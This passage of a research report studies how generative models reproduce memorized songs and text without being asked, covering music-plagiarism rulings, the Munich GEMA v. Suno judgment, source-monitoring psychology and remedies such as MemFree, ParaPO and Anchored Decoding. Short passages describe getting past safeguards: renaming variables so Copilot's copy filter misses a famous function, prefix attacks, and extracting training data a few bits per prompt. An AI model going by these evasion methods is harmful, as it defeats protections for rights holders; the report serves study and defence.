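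The formula also treats the two songs symmetrically, whereas courts judge whether a copied part is substantial by reference to the protected work (Müllensiefen and Cason, 2012). If a new song contains all of a short older chorus among a lot of original material, the symmetrical score will be low. Leaving out the patterns that occur only in the new song fixes this. Choosing between these two versions of the score is similar to choosing between near-verbatim recall and the overlap rate for text. Even one copied chorus is too much for a songwriter who wants to know whether a generated melody is safe to publish.

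### How well the scores predict court decisions

Müllensiefen and Pendzich tested their measures on 20 American cases in which a court had ruled on whether a melody was plagiarized, and the best measure matched about 90% of the rulings. Savage and colleagues also used 20 cases, and percent melodic identity matched about 80% of the rulings.

*Perceptual Vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement* (Yuan, Oishi and colleagues, 2020) compared human and automated judgements with court decisions in 17 cases. Twenty people judged the cases from the full recordings, the melodies alone or the lyrics alone. They agreed with the courts 50–60% of the time in all three conditions, which is hardly better than guessing. Percent melodic identity and a program that compares recorded sound each agreed with the courts in 12 of the 17 cases (71%). The group later repeated the experiment with 40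 cases.

| Number of cases | Best agreement by an algorithm | Agreement by listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Müllensiefen and Pendzich) | about 90% | not tested |
| 20 (Savage and colleagues) | about 80% | not tested |
| 17 (Yuan and colleagues) | 71% | 50–60% |
| 40 (follow-up) | 75% | up to 83% |

These samples are small. Coin flips would match the court's decisions in at least 12 of 17 cases about 7% of the time. The 90% is probably too high, because Müllensiefen and Pendzich tried several kinds of measure on the same 20 cases, and the measure that does best on one set of cases will usually do worse on new ones. The 75% from 40 cases is the most useful figure here, since coin flips would do that well only about once in 900 attempts.

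The follow-up reversed the earlier result for listeners, who did best with the full recordings. The researchers had expected melodies alone to work better, because judges have traditionally emphasized melody. People who read only the lyrics did no better than chance. A recording includes rhythm, chords and instruments that a melody score leaves out, and some cases depend on them. In 2015 a jury decided that "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". The two vocal melodies have little in common, so a program that aligns notes would not have flagged the song.

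Similarity can mislead in the other direction too, because courts also consider whether the defendant could have heard the earlier song. Ronald Selle sued the Bee Gees because "How Deep Is Your Love" resembled his unpublished song "Let It End". In the opening eight bars, 24 notes matched in pitch and position, out of 34 in Selle's song and 40 in theirs, or 65% of the average of the two totals. A jury found for Selle, but in 1983 the judge set the verdict aside because there was no adequate evidence that the Bee Gees could have heard his song.

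The choice of cases probably makes the algorithms look better than they are. Musicologize's *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?* notes that the researchers left out disputes about sampling and disputes about whether the shared music was protected at all, for example because both songs resembled something in the public domain. The argument about common material matters most in those cases. Musicologize also argues that listeners learn less from a melody without its harmony.

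Court decisions are an imperfect standard for this report's subject because a court can find that someone copied and still rule for the defendant if the copied part was trivial or unprotected. To find out whether a song came from memory, we would want cases in which somebody knows the answer independently, as in a laboratory experiment. A music generator can provide such cases if its training data is available.

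### How much similarity is normal?

With known training data, nobody has to infer access from the charts. The remaining problem is that a generator trained on Haydn should sound somewhat like Haydn. Zongyu Yin and colleagues, writing in 2022 on how to measure when an algorithm copies too much, took their baseline from the music itself:

1. They took excerpts from some pieces in a collection and found the most similar passage in the other pieces. This showed how much human composers resemble one another and repeat themselves.
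2. They did the same with excerpts from the algorithm's output.
3. They checked whether the output was less original than the human excerpts.

To compare two passages, their program treats each note as a point, with time on one axis and pitch on the other. It slides one set of points over the other until as many as possible coincide. Sliding the points up or down transposes the passage, so copies in a different key still match. Unlike percent melodic identity, this method works for several instruments at once and takes rhythm into account.

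They applied the method to Music Transformer, a model that generates music as a sequence of notes, after training it on classical string quartets. Its output fell below the baseline for originality. At the point where researchers would normally have stopped training, the model often repeated a single note. When training continued, it began to copy excerpts from the quartets. The model doesn't take written requests, so these copies were unrequested in the same sense as text that a language model generates without a prompt.

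The baseline works like a negative control for style, but it is somewhat lenient. The composers in the collection borrowed from themselves and each other, so an algorithm that borrowed as freely as they did would pass.

Commercial generators produce recordings instead of notes. Roser Batlle-Roca and colleagues (2024) developed MiRA to compare raw audio using several measures of similarity. They tested it in several genres on artificial samples containing known amounts of existing recordings. It could detect exact replication when more than 10% of a sample was copied. In a three-minute song, 10% is 18 seconds, and the most recognizable line of a chorus is often shorter than that.

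That test used exact copies of recordings, with no generator involved, so there were no prompts to classify. It also doesn't show whether MiRA would detect an old melody generated with a new voice and new instruments, since the result wouldn't be an exact copy of any recording.

### Six songs in Munich

The most detailed public comparison of generated songs with their originals comes from a lawsuit over melodies sung in new voices. GEMA, the German rights society that had already won its lyrics case against OpenAI, sued Suno, an American company whose generator turns a written request into a finished recording with vocals. The same court's judgment of July 31, 2026 (LG München I, 2026) covers the music of five songs and the refrain of a sixth, but not their lyrics.

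GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno the original lyrics, the title and a style. They specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement.

| Song | Style in the prompt | Times entered |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German popular song) | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 12 |
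| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain) | Latino Pop | 4 |

Suno didn't dispute that it had trained on all six songs. This established access more firmly than any chart position could, so the argument was about similarity and the prompts.

LG München I asked whether the creative elements of each original were still recognizable. The judges listened to the songs in court and read both sides' expert reports. Exact copying was never a realistic test, because Suno's training process cuts a three-minute song into 3,600 to 18,000 fragments of 10 to 50 milliseconds and is designed to discard some of the detail in each.

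Suno's version of "Forever Young" was the closest to a note-for-note copy. In the main verse melody, the court found one different note, a passing detail in the fourth bar. In the refrain, the generated melody stays on one note where the original drops to another, and both notes belong to the chord underneath. Suno's version also doubles the beat, simplifies some chords and leaves out the trumpet solo at the end. A note-by-note comparison would give a very high score, but a program that compared the sound could easily miss the match.

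"Rasputin" is harder to judge. The generated song's rhythm was identical to the original's in the verses and the refrain, but the refrain's melody was different. The court describes the generated refrain as a second, lower voice to the original tune, like the part a harmony singer would add. Comparing the notes position by position would show much less similarity than a listener hears, because the listener recognizes the rhythm and half hears the missing melody above it.

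The second part of the verse in "Rasputin" clearly resembles the Turkish folk song "Kâtibim", so an expert report set lines of music from "Rasputin", Suno's version and the folk song one above another. If only that part had matched, the model could have learned it from recordings of "Kâtibim". The refrain has no counterpart in the folk song, so the match there is much better evidence that Suno's model had memorized "Rasputin".

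### Did the lyrics dictate the tune?

Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the similarities, because the lyrics' syllable count, stresses and punctuation forced a particular rhythm and melodic contour. LG München I accepted that a composer will usually put a stressed syllable on a strong beat, but found that this leaves the pitches, harmony and tempo open. The same words can become a slow ballad or a fast dance song.

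The court is right about the pitches, since the same words can fit more than one melody. People sing "Amazing Grace" to the tune of "The House of the Rising Sun", for example. If we subtract what the prompt supplied, as we do with copied text, we remove some of the rhythm but none of the melody.

Lyrics can, however, lead a model to reproduce a tune they don't contain. Suno explained that its model learns statistical links between a song's title, genre and lyrics and its musical properties. When a prompt uses details that are rare in the training data, the output tends to have those properties. The complete lyrics of "Forever Young" are about as rare a detail as a user could enter. They work like the opening lines in a prefix attack, except that the model responds with music instead of text.

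In *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study that the judgment cites, Roh and colleagues replaced lyrics with nonsense that kept the sounds, rhymes and rhythm, as the title does with "mom's spaghetti" from Eminem's "Lose Yourself". When given these lyrics, Suno still produced music very close to the original. The sound of the lyrics was enough to bring back the tune without the real words or their meaning.

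A songwriter could in principle do this by accident, by writing new words that happen to scan and rhyme like an old song. That would clearly be unrequested reproduction. But Roh and colleagues designed their lyrics to imitate particular songs, so their study doesn't measure how often it happens by accident.

### One recording out of hundreds

Suno returns two recordings for each prompt, so GEMA's 338 prompts should have yielded 676. GEMA submitted six, one per song, and said that it had chosen the most striking and that the others also infringed.

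Suno argued that GEMA's repeated use of the same prompt was manipulation. The court answered that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the input, weights and probabilities stay the same. This is correct for any single attempt, but GEMA made many attempts and then picked the closest match.

The effect of picking the closest match from many recordings depends on the length of the match. If a model that had never encountered a tune guessed each note correctly half the time, at least one of the 352 recordings for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" would probably have eight correct notes in a row. But a match that runs through verse and refrain, as in "Forever Young", is far too long to be explained this way.

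The six recordings don't show how often prompts produced a recognizable version of a song. If the submitted recording had been the only recognizable one for each song, the rate would have been 1 in 176 prompts (0.6%) for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 1 in 4 (25%) for "Mambo No. 5". The court didn't need to know the true rates. Suno's site had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024, and the court considered the songs available to the public even if prompts produced a recognizable recording only that often.

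### Had GEMA asked for the melodies?

Someone who enters a song's title and complete lyrics has clearly identified the song, but hasn't said whether they want the original melody or a new one. LG München I mentions YouTube tutorials on making cover versions with Suno and treats them as evidence that the company knew what users were doing. The tutorials also suggest that many people who paste in famous lyrics want the original melody, and for those users the reproduction is requested.

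The court held Suno responsible without settling this. As in the OpenAI case, it asked who had determined the output's content, and found that the model had, because the prompts were simple and open-ended. The judgment isn't final, and Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* expects that finding to be a focal point on appeal.

Most people who want a new song would type a genre, a mood and perhaps some lyrics of their own. Neither GEMA nor Roh and colleagues tested such prompts. A synth-pop prompt without the lyrics to "Forever Young" might almost never produce its melody, or might occasionally do so, as the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face. Finding out would require generating many songs from such prompts, searching the whole training collection for similar melodies, and using a baseline like Yin and colleagues' to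 account for similarities common to the genre.

Suno says it now blocks users from entering copyrighted lyrics word for word. GEMA replies that the filter wasn't in place when it sued. Such a filter should stop many requested covers, but because it doesn't check the melody of the output, it wouldn't help a user who entered only a genre and received somebody else's tune.

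## Can people or models tell that what they are producing is a memory?

George Harrison had heard "He's So Fine", but the judge concluded that he didn't recognize it when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". Psychologists explain such mistakes with source-monitoring theory, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993). An encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring* gives the everyday example of telling a joke to the person you heard it from.

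### How people judge where an idea came from

According to this theory, memories aren't labeled with their source, so people have to infer it. They may use remembered details, such as the sound of a voice, the room they were in, or the effort of working something out. If those details are too faint, people rely on rougher cues, such as how familiar the idea feels or how easily it came to mind. For example, someone may feel they invented a tune if it comes to mind easily and they don't remember hearing it.

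People also vary in how strictly they judge whether an idea is new. Someone naming sports in a psychology experiment may write down whatever comes to mind, while a songwriter about to release a single has good reason to consider where the tune came from. The same faint memory might be mistaken for a new idea in the first situation but not in the second.

Richard Marsh, Joshua Landau and Jason Hicks tested whether people can tell, in experiments published in 1997. People mistook others' ideas for their own more often when producing ideas than when taking a recognition test, which showed them ideas and asked where each had come from. They copied less if the experimenters told them to pay attention to where their ideas came from while producing them. So people could have identified some of the ideas they copied, but didn't check where they had come from.

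How well people check where an idea came from also depends on the circumstances. Three experiments in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* (Macrae et al., 1999) varied how similar the sources were, whether people were distracted, and the setting in which they remembered the ideas. All three factors affected how often people mistook someone else's response for their own. Distraction leaves less attention for checking, and similar sources have fewer details that distinguish them.

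### Separating memory from guessing

If Ben claims Ann's idea as his own, he may have forgotten who said it, or he may tend to claim anything he is unsure about. *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* (Batchelder and Riefer, 1990) presents a model for separating such causes in a test where people label each item on a list "mine", "my partner's" or "new". The model treats each answer as the end of a path through a tree, with a probability at every fork.

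| Letter | What it measures | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| D | Chance of recognizing an old item as old | 0.8 |
| d | Chance of knowing whose it was, after recognizing it | 0.7 |
| a | Chance of guessing "mine" for a recognized item of unknown origin | 0.4 |
| b | Chance of guessing that an unrecognized item is old | 0.2 |
| g | Chance of guessing "mine" after guessing that an item is old | 0.5 |

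Ben can call Ann's item his own in two ways. He can recognize it, not know whose it was and guess "mine", or he can fail to recognize it, guess that it is old and then guess "mine". The chance of the error is the sum of the two:

D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.096 + 0.020 = 0.116

So he claims about 12% of Ann's items. The next table changes one value at a time and assumes that Ben remembers his own items as well as hers.

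| Ben's memory and guessing | Ann's item called "mine" | Ben's own item called "my partner's" | Ann's item called "new" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example values | 11.6% | 16.4% | 16% |
| Weaker memory (D = 0.4) | 10.8% | 13.2% | 48% |
| Weaker knowledge of origin (d = 0.4) | 21.2% | 30.8% | 16% |
| More willing to guess "mine" (a = 0.8) | 21.2% | 6.8% | 16% |

The share of Ann's items that Ben claims as his own rises to 21.2% whether he is worse at remembering who said what or more willing to guess "mine", so counting those claims can't distinguish the two causes. His errors about his own items can, because he attributes more of them to someone else if his memory is worse and fewer if he is only more willing to guess "mine".

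Weaker memory hardly affects how many items Ben claims, but it triples the share of Ann's items that he mistakes for new. Mistaking an old item for new is the error most like unrequested reproduction, because someone who wants a new idea will write down an old one if they think it's new. The model therefore gives another reason to measure copying separately in recall tasks and new-idea tasks. But it doesn't predict how often people copy in a new-idea task, because an old item has to come to mind before anyone can misjudge it, and a weaker memory may come to mind less often.

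The model's main weakness is that it treats recognition as all or nothing. The psychologist Kinchla objected, preferring to treat memory as a matter of degree, where people call an item old when its strength passes some cutoff. The reply, *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, argues that most of Kinchla's evidence came from yes-or-no recognition, which is simpler than source monitoring. In *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring*, Riefer, Hu and Batchelder found that several guessing habits can interact and confuse the results, and built a new model to measure them separately from memory.

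### Remembering what a chatbot contributed

People who write with a chatbot have one more source to keep track of. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues asked 184 people for five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. For half of the problems, participants had to take their ideas from a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini. They then expanded each idea into a sentence, again using the chatbot half of the time.

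About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. If they remembered working on one, they said whether the idea and the sentence had come from them or from the AI.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | AI | 64% | 80% |
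| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

When people had written the sentences themselves from a chatbot's ideas, they correctly identified the source of the ideas 38% of the time. Guessing would have been right half of the time, so people were systematically claiming the chatbot's ideas as their own. They remembered working on 97% of these items, so they must have claimed about 60% of the ideas. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was no higher, on average, when they were right.

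The design may have made this worse, because the test showed only the sentence and not the original idea. Many participants said they had used the writing style as a clue, which would mislead them when they had written up the chatbot's idea in their own style. But the theory predicts that people will use such clues to judge an idea's origin when they don't clearly remember it. The result resembles Perfect and Stark's finding that people often claim an idea as their own after improving it, although here participants wrote up the chatbot's idea instead of improving it.

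Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a simplified processing tree, which estimated that people recognized 86% of the items and knew the idea's origin for only 39% of those. When people didn't know the origin, they guessed that the idea was their own rather than the AI's 57% of the time. The first part of the formula above then gives 0.86 × 0.61 × 0.57, so people would claim about 30% of the chatbot's ideas by recognizing them, not knowing their origin and guessing wrong. This average combines ideas people wrote up themselves with ideas the chatbot also wrote up, and the two differed greatly.

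The experiment is relevant because a user who forgets that an idea came from a chatbot has one less reason to check whether the chatbot copied it. It didn't test whether the chatbot had copied its ideas from existing work.

### Detecting recitation from inside a model

The closest equivalent of recognition in a language model would be a signal that differs between memorized and new text. The probability the model gives each token is an obvious candidate, but it can be just as high for common phrases and for text repeated from the prompt. The result can also depend on how researchers test for memorization. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) describes a model trained on 20 planted texts and 20 planted images, and reports three cases in which different tests disagreed.

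Internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing each token, may work better. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied Pythia 1B, a small open model, in four steps:

1. Slonski collected 100 texts that the model had memorized, including speeches, Bible passages and licenses, and matched each with a similar text that it had not memorized.
2. A statistical comparison of 10,000 tokens from these texts identified the activations that differed most between the two groups.
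3. One of those activations supplied the labels for two million tokens from a much larger collection.
4. Slonski trained probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations, to predict the labels.

Slonski's probes agreed with the labels 99.9% of the time, but this is less impressive because the labels came from a single activation inside the same model. Accuracy also stayed near 100% on a separate set that compared memorized texts with new ones of the same kind, which is better evidence.

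The probes made mistakes. They flagged some stock phrases, such as "Click here to", which the model had not memorized in the usual sense. When five memorized speeches preceded a new one, the probe's average reading near the end of the model's computation rose from 0 to 25 out of 100 for the opening of the new speech, then usually fell back to 0.

Slonski also trained a probe to detect repetition from the prompt. Normally, a memorized speech scored 99 for memorization and 3 for repetition. With five exact copies of the speech in the prompt, the memorization score fell to 41 and the repetition score rose to 100. The two probes might help show whether a system is reciting from memory or copying a document it fetched.

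Neither probe detects whether the user asked for the text, so a researcher would still have to examine the request. Slonski also ran the probes on texts chosen in advance, and no published study appears to have tested them while a current chatbot is writing something new for a user.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues borrow from the psychology of reality monitoring, which concerns how people distinguish things they perceived from things they imagined. They gave nine models passages from Wikipedia. Half were from before March 2017 and presumably in the training data, and half were from after February 2018. They ran each model with and without the passage in its prompt, then trained a classifier on how much the model's internal activations changed.

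Accuracy here is the AUC, the chance that a random passage from the training data scores higher than a random new one. Guessing gives 0.5. Tests based on the passages' token probabilities reached only 0.55 to 0.60, while the classifier reached 0.71 to 0.95, depending on the model.

But on another benchmark, the classifier did no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how that benchmark divides its passages. Another possibility is that in the main test the classifier partly learned to tell older Wikipedia text from newer text, since the two groups also differed in date. Even if the classifier does detect training data, it can't show whether a particular answer came from memory or from the passage in the prompt, as Yu and colleagues stress, because a model that has memorized a document can still use the copy in the prompt.

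### Asking the model

Another approach is to ask the model itself. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, gave models a passage from a book alongside three paraphrases and asked which was the original. They repeated each question with the options in all 24 orders, because models tend to favor certain positions.

| | ChatGPT | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the original passage | 72% | 73% |
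| Continued the passage from a 50-token opening | 0.8% | 3.6% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and ten people who tried the task averaged 34%. Models did much worse on books published after their training, so familiarity with the older books probably explains much of their success. Some of that familiarity may have come from quotations and discussions online. Claude had a small advantage because an earlier version of Claude had written the paraphrases. When ChatGPT wrote them instead, Claude's AUC for telling older books from new ones fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

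The gap between the table's two rows resembles the difference between recognition and recall in people. The models could often pick out a passage they couldn't continue. A prefix attack would therefore miss much of the text that still affects a model's answers.

This doesn't mean that a chatbot can warn users when it is copying. Duarte and colleagues supplied both the passage and the alternatives, whereas a chatbot would have to identify a memorized sentence among its own, with nothing to compare it to. They also averaged over about 34 passages per book, while a user needs an answer about a single passage. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would have a chatbot write something new and mark any sentences it had memorized, then compare its marks with a search of its training data.

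### Training a model to name its sources

A model may recognize a passage without being able to identify its source, just as a person can recognize a word without remembering who said it. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to cite its sources. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on all the documents, then used only half of them to teach it to answer questions and cite the right identifier.

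The model correctly answered 88.8% of questions about the other half. Among those correct answers, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time. The identifiers contained parts of people's surnames, which could have helped, but the figure was still 39.8% when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers.

These results came from printing the identifier after every sentence. When it was printed only once, at the end of the document, the model was poor at citing the source unless it also learned to recite the rest of the document first.

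Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved to real documents, including Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, and used their titles as identifiers. Putting the title at the end of each document again worked poorly, with only 2.4% of citations correct for questions about scientific papers. The researchers then added many generated questions and answers, some asking what a named document contained and others asking the model to cite the documents behind an answer. The share of correct citations rose to 32.6%.

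They also tested how often the model could name a document's title from different kinds of information. The documents were fictional, so the model could not have seen them before.

| Information given | Title at end only | With added questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 72.8% |
| A question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 54.2% |

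Naming the source of the model's own answer is the task closest to human source monitoring, and it was the hardest even after the additional training. Simply repeating the documents more often raised the success rate for full documents from 27.0% to 74.6%, but lowered the rate for the model's own answers to 6.0%. A model can therefore learn which title follows a text without being able to use that knowledge when it answers a question.

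Ordinary training can leave a model with knowledge but almost no record of where it came from. GPT-4.1 scored 93% for accuracy on the questions about scientific papers, but none of its citations were correct. Comparing it with Huang and colleagues' own models is somewhat unfair, because they limited those models to a list of valid titles and could not do the same for GPT-4.1.

Both studies tested facts, which a model can put into its own words, and did not test whether the training would help a model name the source of a sentence it had copied into a new story. A correct citation shows that the document supports the answer, but the model could have learned the fact elsewhere. A search of the training data can at least find the matching text.

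### Does the comparison with human memory hold up?

The main objection is that a model has no experience of reading that it could remember. Ben may recall Ann's voice when she said "rowing", or that he was struggling to think of a sport at the time. Training only adjusts a model's weights and does not normally record when the model encountered a sentence or who wrote it.

If a chatbot says that a stanza is by Wordsworth, it has probably learned this as a fact, from pages that print his name next to the poem. For an unsigned blog post, there may be no such fact to learn. The identifiers that Khalifa and colleagues added supply one, but they don't give the model a memory of an event. A chatbot's statement that its poem is original is also generated text, so we can't assume that it reflects a mistaken belief like Harrison's.

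This is a good reason not to explain a model's copying with a theory about human experience. But researchers can still use the psychologists' measurement method, because the processing tree needs only items of known origin and a record of the answers. For a model, the items could be passages from its training data, passages in its prompt and new passages, and the possible answers could be "memorized", "from the prompt" and "new".

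Suppose that one model calls 90% of memorized passages "memorized" but says the same about 85% of new ones, while a second model does so for 60% and 5%. Leaving out the passages in the prompt, the tree estimates recognition as:

D = (rate for memorized passages − rate for new passages) ÷ (1 − rate for new passages)

This gives 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or 0.33, for the first model and 0.55 ÷ 0.95, or 0.58, for the second. The first model flags more memorized text, but mostly because it flags nearly everything. Similarly, if a chatbot attached a warning about copying to every poem, the warnings wouldn't help readers tell which poems were memorized.

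No published study appears to have applied a processing tree to a language model in this way. Kinchla's objection would also be stronger for a language model, because its probabilities and activations vary by degree. The AUC that Yu and colleagues used avoids this problem because it compares scores without assuming that recognition is all or nothing.

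## Can a model be made to quote when asked and not otherwise?

A remedy for unrequested reproduction must stop a model from giving a stanza by Wordsworth to someone who asks for a new poem about spring flowers. It must also let the model reproduce all of "I Wandered Lonely as a Cloud", word for word, when someone asks for it. A chatbot that refused to write any poetry would meet the first requirement but not the second. Most studies of remedies measure only how much copying falls.

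### Filters that check only the output

The simplest remedy is to compare a model's output with its training data and block any matches. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a version called MemFree. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a sequence, for example of ten tokens, that occurs in the training data. If it would, the model has to pick another. MemFree stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a listed sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't listed. An index of the repeated sequences in 800 gigabytes of training text took up only 1.6 gigabytes.

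MemFree takes no account of the request, so it treats a poem the user asked for the same as a stanza copied into a new poem. It also lets near-copies through, and models produced some by changing the punctuation or writing "&" for "and". GitHub's Copilot, whose filter blocked matches of about 150 characters, stopped partway through a famous function from the video game *Quake*. When Ippolito and colleagues gave the variables French names, Copilot finished the function in the same style and the filter didn't block it.

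Developers have since described their own filters. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that the company also uses a Bloom filter, but fills it only with training sequences that internal tests had shown to be easier to extract. If those tests were prefix attacks, the filter may leave out text that tends to appear unrequested. Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* says that its filter is meant to stop Claude from reproducing existing material, but that it sometimes blocks people who weren't trying to get any.

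Unlearning, which is further training to make a model forget chosen texts, has a similar weakness. After Chen and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 8B to target a set of books, the model completed almost none of the test excerpts, down from 15.6%. Copying in creative writing hardly changed, because most of it came from other sources. But the share of famous books and poems that the model could recite on request fell from 26.5% to 17%.

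### Training a model to prefer a paraphrase

Chen and colleagues designed ParaPO to discourage copying in general, without a list of forbidden texts. The training has four steps:

1. They give the model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and compare its next 32 tokens with the real text.
2. They keep the 16,000 passages that the model reproduces most closely.
3. A larger model paraphrases each passage.
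4. They train the original model to prefer the paraphrase to the memorized passage.

The last step minimizes this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new ÷ old probability of the paraphrase) − log(new ÷ old probability of the original)])

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the paraphrase and halves that of the original, the loss falls to 0.63. Training therefore lowers the loss by moving probability away from the memorized wording.

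Another version adds the instruction "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" to each training pair and reverses the preference when the instruction is "Yes". The model should then keep its memorized text but output it only when the instruction allows copying.

The table gives results for the chat model Tulu 3 8B. The creative-writing score is the share of 11-grams (runs of 11 words or word fragments) in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in a large text collection. The recall score is the share of requests for public-domain books and poems that succeed, with success counted as before.

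| Version of the model | Copying in creative writing | Recall on request |
|---|---|---|
| Before ParaPO | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Told to be original, with no extra training | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| ParaPO | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| ParaPO trained on random passages | 7.1% | 24.5% |
| ParaPO with the switch at "No" | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| ParaPO with the switch at "Yes" | 8.6% | 27.5% |

Plain ParaPO does not make a model quote only when asked. It cut copying by more than a third, but the model also lost four-fifths of its ability to recite. Telling the model to be original was arguably worse, since it reduced recitation by more than a third and barely reduced copying.

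The switch works, but neither setting alone makes the model quote when asked and not otherwise. At "No" the model copies less but recites poorly, and at "Yes" it recites and copies about as much as before. To get both 6.3% and 27.5%, a system would have to identify what each request calls for and set the switch correctly. Choosing one setting per request still wouldn't help with a request for an original essay that quotes the opening of the Gettysburg Address, which needs both settings in one answer. The "No" setting also lowered the model's score on one standard test of instruction following from 32.8 to 23.9.

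The version trained on random passages, including many that the model had not memorized, comes closer to quoting only when asked without needing a switch. It reduced copying two-thirds as much as the "No" setting did, and lost only 3.5 percentage points of recall instead of 17.5. Chen and colleagues consider it less effective, mainly because it did less to stop models from continuing book and web excerpts. But that tests what a model can reproduce, and this version looks like the better compromise for someone who sometimes wants a new poem and sometimes an accurate copy of an old one. The advantage may not carry over to other models, since the same training cut Llama 3.1 8B's recall from 26.5% to 15.5%.

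ParaPO mostly shortened copies instead of preventing them. In stories, 11-gram overlap fell from 7.5% to 3.8%, but 5-gram overlap fell only from 97.4% to 97.0%. The researchers suspect that the model learned to start a memorized passage and then depart from it. An 11-gram is far shorter than the usual 50-token minimum, so some of the remaining overlap is probably stock phrases.

ParaPO hasn't been tested on models with more than eight billion weights, where the problem is largest. *CopyBench* (2024) found that literal copying rose from 0.2% with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 to 10.5% with the 70-billion-weight version. ParaPO also did little to reduce copying that doesn't repeat the wording. The share of Tulu's stories that reused several characters from an existing book went from 5.9% to 6.4%.

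### Limiting a strong model with a safer one

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, leave the model's weights alone and change how it picks each token. They pair a strong model, trained on all kinds of text, with a "safe" one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. In one pair, the strong model is Llama 3.1 70B and the safe one is TinyComma, with 1.8 billion weights. At each step, the program combines their probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

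combined probability ∝ (safe probability)^w × (strong probability)^(1 − w)

Suppose the strong model has memorized a novel and gives its next word a probability of 99%, the safe model gives that word 1%, and only one other word is possible. If w is one half, the combination gives each word 50%. The strong model alone would produce ten such words in a row about 90% of the time, but the combination would do so about once in 1,000 attempts.

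The program sets w using a budget that limits how far the combined probabilities can depart from the safe model's. It measures the departure as KL divergence and allows a fixed amount per token. The step in the example uses about 1.6 units. When the two models agree, a step uses almost none of its allowance, and the program saves the remainder for later steps. If the prompt looks memorized, because the strong model assigns much higher probability to parts of it than the safe model does, the budget starts below zero and the safe model has more influence at first.

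This guarantees that the divergence over a whole answer stays within the total budget, but copying can still occur. One setting He and colleagues tried allows one unit per token, so a 200-token answer has a budget of 200 units. If the safe model gives each token of a memorized passage a probability of 5%, copying each token uses about 3 units, and copying 50 tokens uses about 150. The guarantee permits that copy if the rest of the answer leaves enough of the budget unused.

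The debt applies at the start because He and colleagues found that copying usually began early when they used excerpts from novels as prompts. But in a new story written on request, a memorized passage could begin anywhere, including after the program has built up a large budget.

The guarantee is a form of near access-freeness, a standard proposed by Vyas, Kakade and Barak, whose method for combining two models came up earlier. In the version that Cohen analyzes, the following must hold for every copyrighted work and every prompt:

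chance that the model copies the work ≤ 2^k × chance that a model trained without the work does so

If the second chance is one in a trillion and k is 10, the first is at most about one in a billion. Anchored Decoding normally limits an average rather than the largest ratio, so this inequality doesn't apply to it directly. He and colleagues also built a version that limits the worst case. It had a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy.

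Near access-freeness is weak against prompts that depend on the work. In Cohen's example, a description of a Dr. Seuss book's ideas raised the book's probability from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 1. That corresponds to a k of about 166, which is too large for the inequality to exclude anything. The standard also covers only one prompt at a time. Cohen describes a model that meets it, yet a user can still extract its training data a few bits per answer by sending a fixed series of prompts.

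To measure how much the methods reduced quality, He and colleagues compared them at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the strong model and the safe model. They measured copying on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. They measured factual accuracy as the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported, and had another model grade fluency from 1 to 5.

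| Method, with Llama 3.1 70B and TinyComma | Factual accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| MemFree | 37% | 3.2 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 |

Anchored Decoding gave the best quality at this level of protection and slowed the strong model by only about 10%. MemFree reached that level with only one of the six model pairs. Still, almost half of the claims in the biographies were unsupported, though some of those errors would have occurred without the limit.

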